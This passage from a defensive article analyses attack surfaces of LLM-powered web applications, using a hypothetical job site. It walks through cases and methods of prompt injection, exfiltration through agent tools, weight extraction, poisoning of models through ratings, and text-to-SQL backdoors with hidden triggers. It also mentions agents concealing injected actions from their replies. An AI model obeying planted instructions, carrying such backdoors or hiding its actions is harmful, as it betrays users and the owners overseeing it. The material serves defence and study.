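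That stops data from getting out, but a planted lead could still cause the agent to give the employee a false answer, much as on the job site. Noma also advised customers to check form entries for prompt injection. This is worth doing, but a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would have found none in this list of questions. A shorter description field wouldn't have helped much either, because the text was only a few hundred characters long.

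Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) include another measure, from 25 August, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The company made its agents ask for human confirmation before actions such as resetting a password or cancelling an order. Confirmation is more useful against stored injection than against a direct attack, in which the attacker would be asked to confirm. A user who asked about a job and received a request to change John Doe's email address would have good reason to refuse. This measure wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, though, because displaying an image wasn't one of the listed actions.

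### Text from outside the application

The attacker in each of these cases used one of the application's own public inputs. He needed less access than the interface-only attacker has, since he could use a form without using the chatbot. If the application also reads outside websites or a user's email, an attacker doesn't need the form either. He can put his text on a page he owns or send it in a message, then wait for someone's assistant to read it.

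Alpay and Alpay treat all of this as one channel. Their attacker can influence retrieved content, including web pages, emails, documents and support tickets, while the user's request is harmless. That makes sense for testing a model, which receives the text in the same way wherever it came from, but the origin matters to a site owner. The job site's server can record which account submitted a posting, limit its length, hold it for review and delete it later, but the owner has none of these controls over somebody else's website.

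Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case of this kind that the security company Snyk documented. A programmer's AI assistant could call a tool that runs commands on Amazon's cloud service. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code repository file, telling the model to append an extra command whenever it used the tool. If the programmer gave the assistant that file and asked for a list of stored data, the extra command would run too. The attacker would need no connection to the programmer's computer or to the assistant.

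In one hypothetical scenario, a user visits a malicious website while logged in to an assistant that keeps long-term notes about them. The website makes the user's browser send the assistant's server a request to save a false note, for example about which account should receive payments. The browser attaches the user's login cookie automatically, so a server without the usual protections accepts the request. The attacker has then stored a false note inside the application by using the user's access, without having any of their own.

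Email can also be hard to classify. If the application turns messages sent to a support address into tickets, that address is a public input, and the owner can screen the messages there. An employee's private mailbox is not a public input, even if an assistant later searches it.

Since the job site's owner added the tool that reads employers' websites, an employer can change text the tool reads without sending the job site's server any request that would show the change. Staff could check every new posting and follow its link before publishing it, but the employer can still change his website an hour later.

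## What the assumption excludes and how firm each exclusion is

Most of the attacks described so far begin without access to the server, the database or the model's weights, and several end with control of the database or the server. Studies usually exclude more than these three kinds of access, sometimes without listing the other exclusions. They tend to leave out the people who build and run the site, its software suppliers, eavesdroppers on the network, anyone who can tamper with the model's training data, and ordinary web flaws. Some also leave out attacks that only run up costs or make the site unavailable.

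An exclusion that holds on one site may fail on another, and an attacker can sometimes undo it with nothing but the public interface.

| What studies exclude | Likely reason | Can someone with only the interface get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Visitors to a website don't have them | No known way through a chat page, and no need if the weights are public |
| Training data | Training normally ends before the attacker arrives | Yes, if somebody trains on visitors' messages or ratings |
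| Software suppliers | They act before the site opens | No, but a visitor can set off what a supplier planted |
| Insiders | They already have the access an attacker wants | Only by getting into an insider's account or session |
| Server and database | An attacker who had them wouldn't need the chatbot | Yes, through the application's own privileges |
| Ordinary web flaws | Established tests already cover them | Yes, if the site has any |
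| Interception of traffic | Encryption normally prevents it | No, apart from the attacker's own traffic |
| Cost and availability | Tests could harm real sites | Yes, a chat box is enough |

### Weights that anyone can download

The job site's owner rents his model from OpenAI, so excluding weight access describes this site accurately.

If the owner switches to an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, and runs it on his own server, the attacker can download the same model and examine it as closely as he likes. "No weight access" then means only that the attacker can't change the deployed weights.

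An attacker with a private copy of the model can compute its gradients, which a chat page never exposes. He can use them to search for adversarial suffixes that work on the same model the site uses. He can also make unlimited attempts on his copy, rerun a successful message a few times to check that it works reliably, and only then send it to the site.

This rehearsal is less reliable the more the attacker's copy of the rest of the prompt differs from the site's. He can look up LangChain's template and may be able to extract the owner's additions, but he can't know which job postings the site will retrieve next week. If the owner has fine-tuned the model on private data, the site's weights also differ from his, and an attack that works on his copy may fail on the site. The difference is larger still if he prepares the attack on an open model and uses it against a closed one. Earlier research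 found that adversarial suffixes can transfer between models, but the attacker has to try his own on the target to find out whether it does.

A study that attacks an open-weight chatbot only through its chat box may therefore test a weaker attacker than the site will face.

### Extracting weights through a programming interface

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that paying customers could recover a small part of a closed model's weights. The attack exploited the last step in a model's calculation. To choose the next token (a word or part of one), a model first condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, its hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

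$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ the hidden state and $z$ the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, the size of the hidden state. The early Llama models, for example, computed 32,000 logits from between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The lists of logits can therefore vary in only $h$ independent ways. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, every further one is a linear combination of those already collected, and the attacker can find $h$ by counting the independent lists. A standard decomposition of the collected lists also yields $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

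The researchers knew of no provider that showed customers complete lists of logits. But OpenAI's programming interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number of their choice, the logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$, pushing it into the top five next to $R$, the token that was likeliest anyway. The returned log-probabilities $y$ then gave the difference between the original logits:

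$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

One query covered four tokens in this way, and the attacker repeated it until he had the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they reported costs of $200 and $800 to find the size of the hidden state, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost ten times as much. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. But they saw no obvious way to get beyond this one layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

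An ordinary chat page offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias. The researchers also devised versions of the attack that work without log-probabilities, but these still need logit bias. An attacker who wanted access to both would do better to open an account with the model provider than to go through a chatbot. The attacker could also use an API key exposed by an insecure plugin.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, later inferred a smaller detail, the number format of a model's logits, from a single API call. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the researchers searched for a shift that would turn the returned values back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The method again requires log-probabilities,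 and it reveals something about how OpenAI runs its models but none of the weights.

The exclusion is therefore quite firm for a closed model behind a chat page. An attacker can still use distillation, which means training another model to imitate the closed model's replies, but this only copies its behaviour approximately and doesn't recover the weights.

### When visitors' ratings become training data

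On the job site that Pedro and colleagues built, excluding training data is reasonable because OpenAI trained the model and the site owner does no training. That changes if the owner adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the chat and fine-tunes a model on the ratings, or trains one on saved conversations. Visitors then influence the weights without access to them. Model providers also use ratings from ordinary users to update their models.

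*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use ratings to get a model trained on a false answer he chose, even though visitors can only rate answers, not write them. He asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true answer or a false one that he supplies, and he gives a thumbs-up whenever he gets the false one. His rating then enters the training data together with the false answer, which the model itself produced.

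The coin flip is there for a reason. Training on ratings makes the model more likely to give answers that people liked. If the model never gives the false answer, the attacker has nothing to upvote. If it always does, his upvote can hardly make the answer more likely. He therefore wants a prompt $x_p$ to which the model $\pi$ gives the false answer $y_p$ about as often as the true answer $y$:

$$\pi(y_p \mid x_p) \approx \pi(y \mid x_p)$$

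The attacker can also append the question he expects others to ask, so that the model learns to connect that question with the false answer.

Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They report that one user's prompts and ratings could make it state invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code, and that hundreds of interactions were enough. To find an upper limit, they also put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

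A single user would rarely supply a tenth of a large provider's ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which would make large providers easier to attack than the one-tenth figure suggests. But the ratings in their study were simulated, and a provider may well filter real ones before training. A small website seems a more likely target, because 200 ratings might be most of what its owner has collected.

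### A query-writing model with a backdoor

*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what poisoned training data can do to a model that writes database queries. The attacker fine-tunes a model to contain a backdoor, then publishes it for others to use. The model works normally until a question contains a certain trigger, then writes a harmful query.

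The triggers are inconspicuous. One is a second question mark at the end of the question, and another is the word "sudo" at the beginning. For each poisoned example, the attacker adds a trigger to an ordinary question and changes the matching query. One change turns the condition that limits the results into a comment, so the database ignores it and returns every row. Others add a condition that is always true, delete the table or make the database wait for hours.

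The researchers used Spider, a public collection whose training set has 7,000 questions with matching queries. Poisoning 0.44% of the training set, or about 31 examples, made the comment attack succeed on 79.41% of test questions that contained the trigger. They counted a success only if the query included the planted change and ran. Poisoning 0.24%, about 17 examples, still gave a success rate of 61.33%, but poisoning 0.11%, about eight examples, gave 0%.

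These figures come from small models. The 79.41% is for T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. Lin and colleagues describe its performance on ordinary questions as good at every poisoning rate, but at the 0.44% rate its accuracy fell from 61.51% to 56.29%, which an attentive developer might notice. With ten times as many poisoned examples, accuracy was 60.93% and the attack succeeded 85.81% of the time. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore do better by poisoning more examples.

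Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the backdoor and sometimes strengthened it. Two tools for checking SQL also missed every malicious query, though such tools mainly check style and syntax. In the published example, one tool's only warning was that WHERE should start a new line.

The database defences discussed for the job site would contain much of the damage. A read-only account can't delete a table, and query rewriting still limits which private rows a query can return. Neither stops a deliberately slow query, so the owner would also need a time limit on queries.

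A visitor to the job site couldn't easily plant this backdoor, because each poisoned example needs an altered query as well as a question. If the owner trained on rated answers, an attacker might get the model to write the altered query and then upvote it, but neither study seems to have tried this with database queries.

Once the backdoor exists, anyone with access to the chat box can activate it by typing two question marks. An attacker who knows the trigger can do this deliberately, and an impatient visitor will eventually do it by accident. Lin and colleagues found no double question marks in the datasets they examined, but people on real websites surely type them.

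### Suppliers

Site owners trust more companies than they may realise. Kaya and colleagues treat the model provider and the application's developer as trusted. Seven of the 17 plugins they examined use a key that the site owner buys from the model provider. The other ten add another party, because they are commercial services that operate between the visitor's browser and the provider. The owner doesn't have to manage a key, but the plugin's maker can read and alter the messages.

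A supplier can also pass on somebody else's attack. Lin and colleagues mention replacing a trusted model with a poisoned one during a routine update, and adding bad examples to a public dataset that other developers use. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) had already considered malicious suppliers, but its backdoor was cruder and used a complete, fixed sentence to trigger each harmful command. The paper attributes the risk partly to a lack of transparency in the supply chain.

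Some supplier failures involve no malice. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, mentions a problem in open-source software that ChatGPT depended on, which exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection in the model wouldn't have prevented that exposure.

### Insiders and malicious developers

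The job site's developer doesn't need prompt injection, because he writes the prompt and can probably read the database. Giving an attacker the same access would show little about how well the site resists strangers. But excluding the developer also excludes cases in which he uses the site to attack its visitors.

*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases. The researchers examined custom GPTs, chatbots that people configure and publish on OpenAI's platform, and considered malicious makers as well as malicious users. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to correct a tax form. The chatbot fixes the mistakes but also changes a digit of the user's social security number and sends the data elsewhere. The researchers identified 26 possible attacks on or through these chatbots and confirmed 19 of them at least partly.

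*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared insiders with outsiders on a shopping chatbot. The insider controls the application and wants it to favour a certain product. Without an attack, at most 2% of replies showed that bias. When the insider added an instruction to the customer's question, 62% of replies did with GPT-3.5 and 99% with GPT-4. When the insider changed the system prompt, the figures rose to 97% and 100%. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones may be no harder for an insider to steer, since a good model follows its system prompt.

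In a second test, the attackers tried to get toxic replies. The insider who changed the system prompt succeeded every time, while an outsider who had poisoned the application's database succeeded in 78–100% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. Jiang and colleagues assume that this outsider has compromised the database, but on the job site he could add his text through the form for new postings.

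One proposal is to use digital signatures, which would let the user and the model provider detect changes the application made to their messages. A site's visitors couldn't set this up alone, because the provider would have to take part.

Jiang and colleagues also count an intruder as an insider once they have taken over the application, for example with stolen credentials. The exclusion of insiders is therefore only as firm as the site's ordinary security. On the McHire recruitment platform, a visitor could gain administrator access by guessing the login "123456".

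### The server and the database as a starting point

The assumption excludes access to the server and the database only at the start of the attack. In the study by Pedro and colleagues, the attacker began without a database account and gained full read and write access through the chatbot's account. Code execution through a prompt can give an attacker similar control over the server.

In a study, "no database access" is an assumption about the attacker, so a site owner can't take it as a finding or as a description of his own site. If his site has an ordinary flaw, an attacker may have database access from the start.

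### An exposed administration page

Kaya and colleagues note that website plugins have a long record of flaws such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and that popular plugins aren't necessarily safer. Researchers who study prompt injection leave these flaws out so they can tell what the model contributed to an attack. They can therefore miss cases like the chatbot that gave Black Lantern Security's tester 100 rows of customer data.

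The tester found the chatbot when a routine scan of the client's internet-facing systems turned up a new website. It was a development version, apparently never meant for the public. When he opened the page, it immediately gave him an administrator's session, probably because the developers had wanted to avoid logging in. A dashboard showed past chats with the AI and the raw data behind them.

He had all this before he sent the chatbot a single message.

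The chatbot's replies also described how it turned requests into SQL and passed them to other AI agents, which ran them on the database. The replies showed the tester the queries and listed the tables that the agents could read. The chatbot refused to reveal server settings or run system commands, but it answered almost any request that looked like a question about the data. The development version was connected to real customer records, although invented ones would have been enough for testing.

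Black Lantern Security classified the result as excessive agency leading to the disclosure of sensitive information. That seems fair, but the firm doesn't report trying the chatbot without the administrator's session, so it is hard to tell how much the session contributed. The chatbot might have given the same rows to any visitor, or the application might have given administrators wider access. A study that excludes ordinary web flaws would have missed the whole attack if the session was necessary, but only the exposed dashboard if it wasn't.

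### Interception of traffic

Someone who could intercept Alice's connection to the job site could read her questions and replace the answers. Studies rarely consider this attacker, presumably because websites normally encrypt the connection and the threat is just as great for a site without a chatbot.

An attacker with interface access can't read other people's traffic, but he can read his own, including data that the page doesn't display. That is how Kaya and colleagues saw the tool results that a popular plugin sent to the browser.

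The attacker can also time the replies. Lin and colleagues describe a long-known technique in which a query makes the database wait a few seconds if, say, a name starts with A. If an attacker got the model to write such a query, he could work out a hidden value letter by letter from the delays, even if the chatbot never showed him a result. A filter that allows all SELECT statements might let this query through. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker learns nothing from timing.

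A chatbot also adds connections that visitors never see, such as the one between the site's server and the model provider. Lin and colleagues mention an attacker who redirects questions meant for a genuine model to a poisoned one. This attacker would need some control over the site's settings or network, which a visitor doesn't start with.

### Running up the bill

An attacker needs only the chat box to cost the owner money, so leaving this out of a threat model is purely a decision about scope. Model providers typically charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. If a question uses $T_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $T_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, at prices of $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ dollars per million, it costs

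$$C = \frac{P_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}} + P_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Prices differ widely between models and change often, so this example uses invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The job site calls the model twice for each question. Suppose Alice's question takes 2,500 input tokens over both calls, mostly for the template and the retrieved rows, and 300 output tokens. The question then costs the owner 0.8 cents.

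An attacker instead pastes in 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, and asks for a very long answer. Many current models can accept a question of that length, though early ones couldn't. LangChain puts the question into both prompts, so the input rises to about 202,500 tokens. With 8,100 output tokens, the question costs 48.6 cents, about 60 times as much as Alice's.

| Questions sent all day from one account | Cost per question | Cost per day |
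|---|---|---|
| Like Alice's, 20 an hour | $0.008 | $3.84 |
| Oversized, 20 an hour | $0.486 | $233 |
| Oversized, one a second | $0.486 | About $42,000 |
| At most 500 extra tokens in the question and 500 in the answer, 20 an hour | $0.013 | $6.24 |

The rate limit prevents the worst case, but the owner also needs limits on length. Five accounts would multiply each daily figure by five. The SQL agent could raise the figures further, because it may call the model many times for one question and resend much of the same text with each call.

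Attackers can also target availability directly, for example by asking a question that triggers an enormous database query. Tao and colleagues list the fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer can't do anything else. OpenAI gives each conversation with a custom GPT that can run code its own virtual system, so a fork bomb there should mainly disrupt the attacker's own chat. On a website that runs such code on its main server, it would disrupt the service for every user.

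A spending cap protects the owner from a huge bill, but it also lets an attacker make the chatbot unavailable by using up the budget. At the prices above, a single rate-limited attacker would use up a monthly budget of $100 in about ten hours if there were no length limits. Of the 37 visible chatbots that didn't answer when Kaya and colleagues checked live sites, 13 reported that they were out of OpenAI quota, and one had exceeded its plan with a commercial plugin. Nothing suggests that attackers were responsible, and the owners may have stopped paying.

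## What the defender may rely on

The owner of the job site controls the server code, the login system, the database permissions and the network rules. Text alone can't change these unless he has given the chatbot the power to do so. He can't control what visitors type or what employers write in their postings. The model is harder to classify because he chose it and it usually follows his instructions, but its input also includes text from strangers.

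The defender can design the site on the assumption that the model follows the developer's instructions apart from occasional lapses, in which case a rule in the system prompt counts as protection. Alternatively, the defender can assume that once the model has read an attacker's text, its output may be whatever the attacker wants. The system prompt may still make attacks rarer in that case, but the defender can't count on it when estimating how much damage is possible.

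*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues for the second assumption. An operating system doesn't rely on a program to leave other programs' files alone, and the paper argues that applications should treat models the same way. The owner then has to trust only the policy on what is allowed, the code that checks requests against it, and the systems that both run on. That code must check every request before it is carried out, and the model must not be able to alter the code. The same checks also stop harmful requests that the model makes by mistake.

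### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

David C gives similar advice in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which compares prompt injection with SQL injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so developers could fix SQL injection at its root by keeping the two apart. A language model has no such distinction, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training models to rank instructions, marking outside text as data and detecting attacks are all attempts to add one. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

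This argument explains why nobody can point to the part of a model that guarantees the separation of instructions from data, as a developer can with a prepared statement. It doesn't show how often a well-trained model will confuse the two, since people also read orders and quotations with the same eyes and seldom mix them up.

He mainly recommends limiting what the system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a model. Measures that make injection harder, such as marking outside text, supplement these limits. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always reword, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites without protection, and he fears prompt injection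 will follow the same pattern.

A simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. On a job site, for example, the model's first call reads only Alice's question, so the resulting query should run with Alice's privileges. The second call reads job postings. The employers who write them have no rights over Alice's account, so from then on the model shouldn't have any either.

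This doesn't limit the chatbot that runs one query per question, because its second call only writes the answer. The SQL agent could not query Alice's profile after reading a posting, so it would need to fetch her profile first to compare it with the postings.

### A low success rate and an enforced rule

The best argument for trusting the model is that newer models resist attacks that worked easily in 2023. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's direct attacks all failed on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that checking generated SQL may add little if the model already refuses to write destructive commands, but they don't consider such refusals a guarantee.

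*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend from 949 tests with planted instructions on each of five models. GPT-4.1 followed the instructions in 36.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The paper warns that stronger attacks, adapted to GPT-5.5, might still have worked.

People who can adapt their attacks do succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, the newest from late 2025. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would read during its work, such as an email. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its final reply.

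Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had more information than most real attackers, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, but they couldn't send the agent a follow-up message. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants apparently weren't running out of ideas that worked.

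A rate of 0.5% describes the attempts that people made in one test. It may change with a better attacker, a different prompt or the next version of the model. An enforced rule instead describes what the application does with any output at all. Let $P_u$ be the set of actions that user $u$ may take, and $A(y, u)$ the action that the application performs when the model outputs $y$ in that user's session. The rule is

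$$A(y, u) \in P_u \cup \{\text{no action}\} \quad \text{for every } y$$

The formula doesn't include the attacker's text, so a developer can check the code without guessing what attackers will write. Switching models doesn't change the result.

Rules can fail too, because developers make mistakes. The position paper describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code asked the user before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code read secret keys and ping a computer name that contained them. Looking up that name then sent the keys to the attacker. A developer can fix a mistake like this by correcting the list of permitted commands once, and the fix works however the attacker words his next instruction.

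### The worst request for each action

Suppose the job site's chatbot can search postings, show and change the visitor's own profile, and read employers' websites. For each action, the owner can ask what would happen if the model made the worst possible request, even without knowing how an attacker would cause it.

| Action | Worst request | Control outside the model | What the attacker can still do |
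|---|---|---|---|
| Search postings | Delete a table, or read private ones | A database role that can only read postings | Influence which postings Alice sees |
| Show the profile | Show somebody else's | A database role or function tied to the logged-in user | Bring Alice's own details into the conversation |
| Change the profile | Replace John Doe's email address | An ownership check and human approval | Propose a bad change to Alice's own profile |
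| Read an employer's website | Open an internal page, or send Alice's phone number to an outsider | Addresses that the server builds itself, and an outbound network rule | Put false information on his own website |
| Display the answer | Run a script in Alice's browser | Output encoding | Tell Alice something false |

These controls predate chatbots. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's risks for LLM applications with long-known software weaknesses. For example, it matches excessive agency with missing authorization.

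The database role, or account, for searching needs no access to the users table, so even a perfect attack on the model can't get a phone number through it. For profiles, PostgreSQL can attach a condition to the users table so that each role sees only its own row. If the chatbot connects with Alice's role, the model can write any query and still retrieve only Alice's record. (Query rewriting, which Pedro and colleagues proposed, has the same effect in the application's code.)

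The attacker may in effect be writing the SQL, so it matters how the database identifies the visitor. Many applications use one shared role and store the visitor's ID in a session setting, which the condition on the table then reads. This works well when developers have written all the queries. But a SELECT statement in PostgreSQL can call a function that changes such a setting, so a query could replace user 1's ID with user 2's. Connecting with a powerful role and then switching to Alice's has a similar weakness, because a later query can switch back.

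A simpler design does not let the model write SQL for private data. The server can offer a tool that takes no arguments and returns the logged-in user's profile, so the model cannot use it to request anyone else's. A tool for changing the profile would take only the field and its new value, and the server would enforce ownership by adding the user's ID from the login session. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and less wherever possible.

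All these checks let a request through if it concerns Alice's own data and comes from her own session, even when an instruction in a job posting caused it. The attacker then has to get the data out. If he is an employer, the chatbot's website tool is supposed to read his site. A model that writes the full address can add Alice's phone number to it, and the attacker will find the number in his server's logs. Blocking requests to internal machines doesn't prevent this. The model should therefore supply only the employer's ID, and the application's server should look up the address in the employer's record.

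An outbound network rule limits the damage if that code has a bug. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to listed destinations, which on this site would include the employers' registered domains. They also recommend that administrative pages require a login wherever the request comes from.

Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so the browser displays a script as text. If the owner wants the chatbot to use formatting, the page should still remove images hosted at outside addresses, because loading one can send data to that address, as in the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce. The page must also treat links as untrusted, since the user may click them.

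### What an approval has to prove

Alice can lose her account if someone changes her email address, so the site should ask her before changing it. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence that monitors an agent's tool calls, does not accept a model's claim that someone has approved an action as evidence of approval. The approval has to be authentic, and the system has to protect the record of it.

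The job site's server code should write the confirmation message, show the old and new addresses, and accept only a click on a button tied to that exact change. If Alice typed "yes" into the chat instead, the model could apply her consent to a different change.

Approval also depends on people reading what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. They also consider it impractical for an agent that queries a database to ask for approval before every step, because users would get far too many requests. The job site could ask for confirmation only before rare changes, such as a new email address, and never before a search.

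### What remains after all the checks

The attacker can still make the chatbot give false answers, as Pedro and colleagues did with a planted posting. None of the controls in the table would stop this. The server could show the matching postings straight from the database next to the model's answer, so that Alice could notice that some are missing from the answer.

The attacker can also misuse permitted actions. He can copy all the public postings through the chatbot, run up the owner's bill as far as the query limits allow, or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat this last misuse as a real risk to a company's reputation.

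How much this matters depends on what people do with the answers. Alice may miss a good job because of a false answer, which is bad but probably tolerable. If a chatbot told people which medicines they could safely combine, the same weakness could be reason enough not to build it.

### Six ways to separate text from decisions

The remaining risks are smaller if the attacker's text never reaches the part of the system that makes decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

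| Pattern | How it could work on the job site | What the chatbot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a ready-made search and fills in "London"; it never sees the results | Answers to questions the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any posting | The ability to change course after seeing the results |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each posting and returns only yes or no | Questions that don't divide into small, identical parts |
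| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work; a model without tools reads the postings | Plans that depend on what the postings say |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it sees any posting | Cases that the program doesn't cover |
| Context minimisation | The application removes Alice's question before the model words the answer | Answers that take up her exact wording |

Their case study of an SQL agent suggests a simple change to the job site. Ordinary code, rather than a model, would process the query results. The owner could drop LangChain's second call to the model and display the retrieved rows as a table. An instruction in a posting would then never reach a model. Alice would lose the written summary, and the chatbot couldn't notice a useless result and try another query.

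One suggested design for an assistant that screens CVs gives each CV to a separate model, which returns only a fixed set of fields, such as years of experience. A candidate can still trick the model into overstating their experience, much as they could by lying in an ordinary CV, but they can't make the assistant reject the other candidates.

Most of these patterns protect an honest user from other people's text. When the visitor is the attacker, his own message produces the plan or the program. Action selection limits him to prepared actions, and context minimisation can keep his message from shaping the reply. The other four patterns still need the database role and the ownership check.

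Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness but do not measure it. Measurements exist for CaMeL, a system combining the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

### CaMeL and what it costs

Suppose Alice asks which of the best-paid jobs in London allow remote work. In CaMeL, a planning model sees her question and descriptions of the tools, but no postings. It writes a Python program, which might look like this in simplified form:

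```
jobs = search_postings(city="London", sort="salary", limit=20)
remote = [job for job in jobs
          if ask_reader("Does this job allow remote work?", job, answer="yes/no")]
show(remote)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls a second model, which reads the postings but can't use tools. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records the source of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those sources against a policy, such as one that forbids sending private data to people who aren't entitled to it. An instruction in a posting can make the second model wrongly answer "yes", but it can't add a step to the program.

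Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from an industrial maintenance benchmark, in which a coordinating agent passes work to four specialised ones. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A single chatbot with simpler tasks might lose less. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, which would presumably have lowered the success rate further by blocking some tool calls.

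Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a search revealed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add it, but CaMeL could follow only the paths already in its program. The planning model also needed an exact description of the form each tool's results would take, since it couldn't look at them first.

CaMeL's protection can break down when agents work together. In one example, a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent all used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating and database agents kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the notification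 agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email too.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps data out of the instructions. In their tests with planted instructions, averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

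CaMeL doesn't stop every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, shows that an injection into a dual-LLM system can't add a tool call but can still make an answer wrong. If the second model can read private notes, the wrong answer can include them, and the program may then send that answer to someone.

Labels that record where data came from can prevent that, but they may miss information revealed by which path the program takes. Suppose the second model can read Alice's profile, and the job site's program messages employer A if the model answers "yes" and employer B otherwise. A planted instruction could make the model answer "yes" only if Alice is unemployed. Neither message mentions her employment status, but an attacker who knows about the instruction can infer it from which employer the program messages.

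### What the logs must record

If an instruction in a job posting makes the SQL agent change John Doe's email address while Alice is asking about jobs, a log of the chat window would show an ordinary question and answer. In the competition, most attacks counted as successful only if the final reply gave no sign of them, so a log of replies could look equally harmless.

David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything that enters and leaves the model, along with tool use and calls to other software. To trace the attack on John Doe, the owner of the job site would need:

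- the full list of messages the server sent to the model, with their roles, and the versions of the model and system prompt
- the account and conversation, with the messages in order
- the ID, author and exact text of each posting the model read, because the employer may edit it afterwards
- every query or tool call that the model requested, including its arguments and result
- each decision to allow or refuse a request, and each human approval
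- the answer as the browser received it.

Attackers usually need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it works. But some controls block a request without producing an error. If a PostgreSQL role can see only Alice's row, a query for John Doe's row returns nothing. The owner will notice the attempt only if the log contains the query itself.

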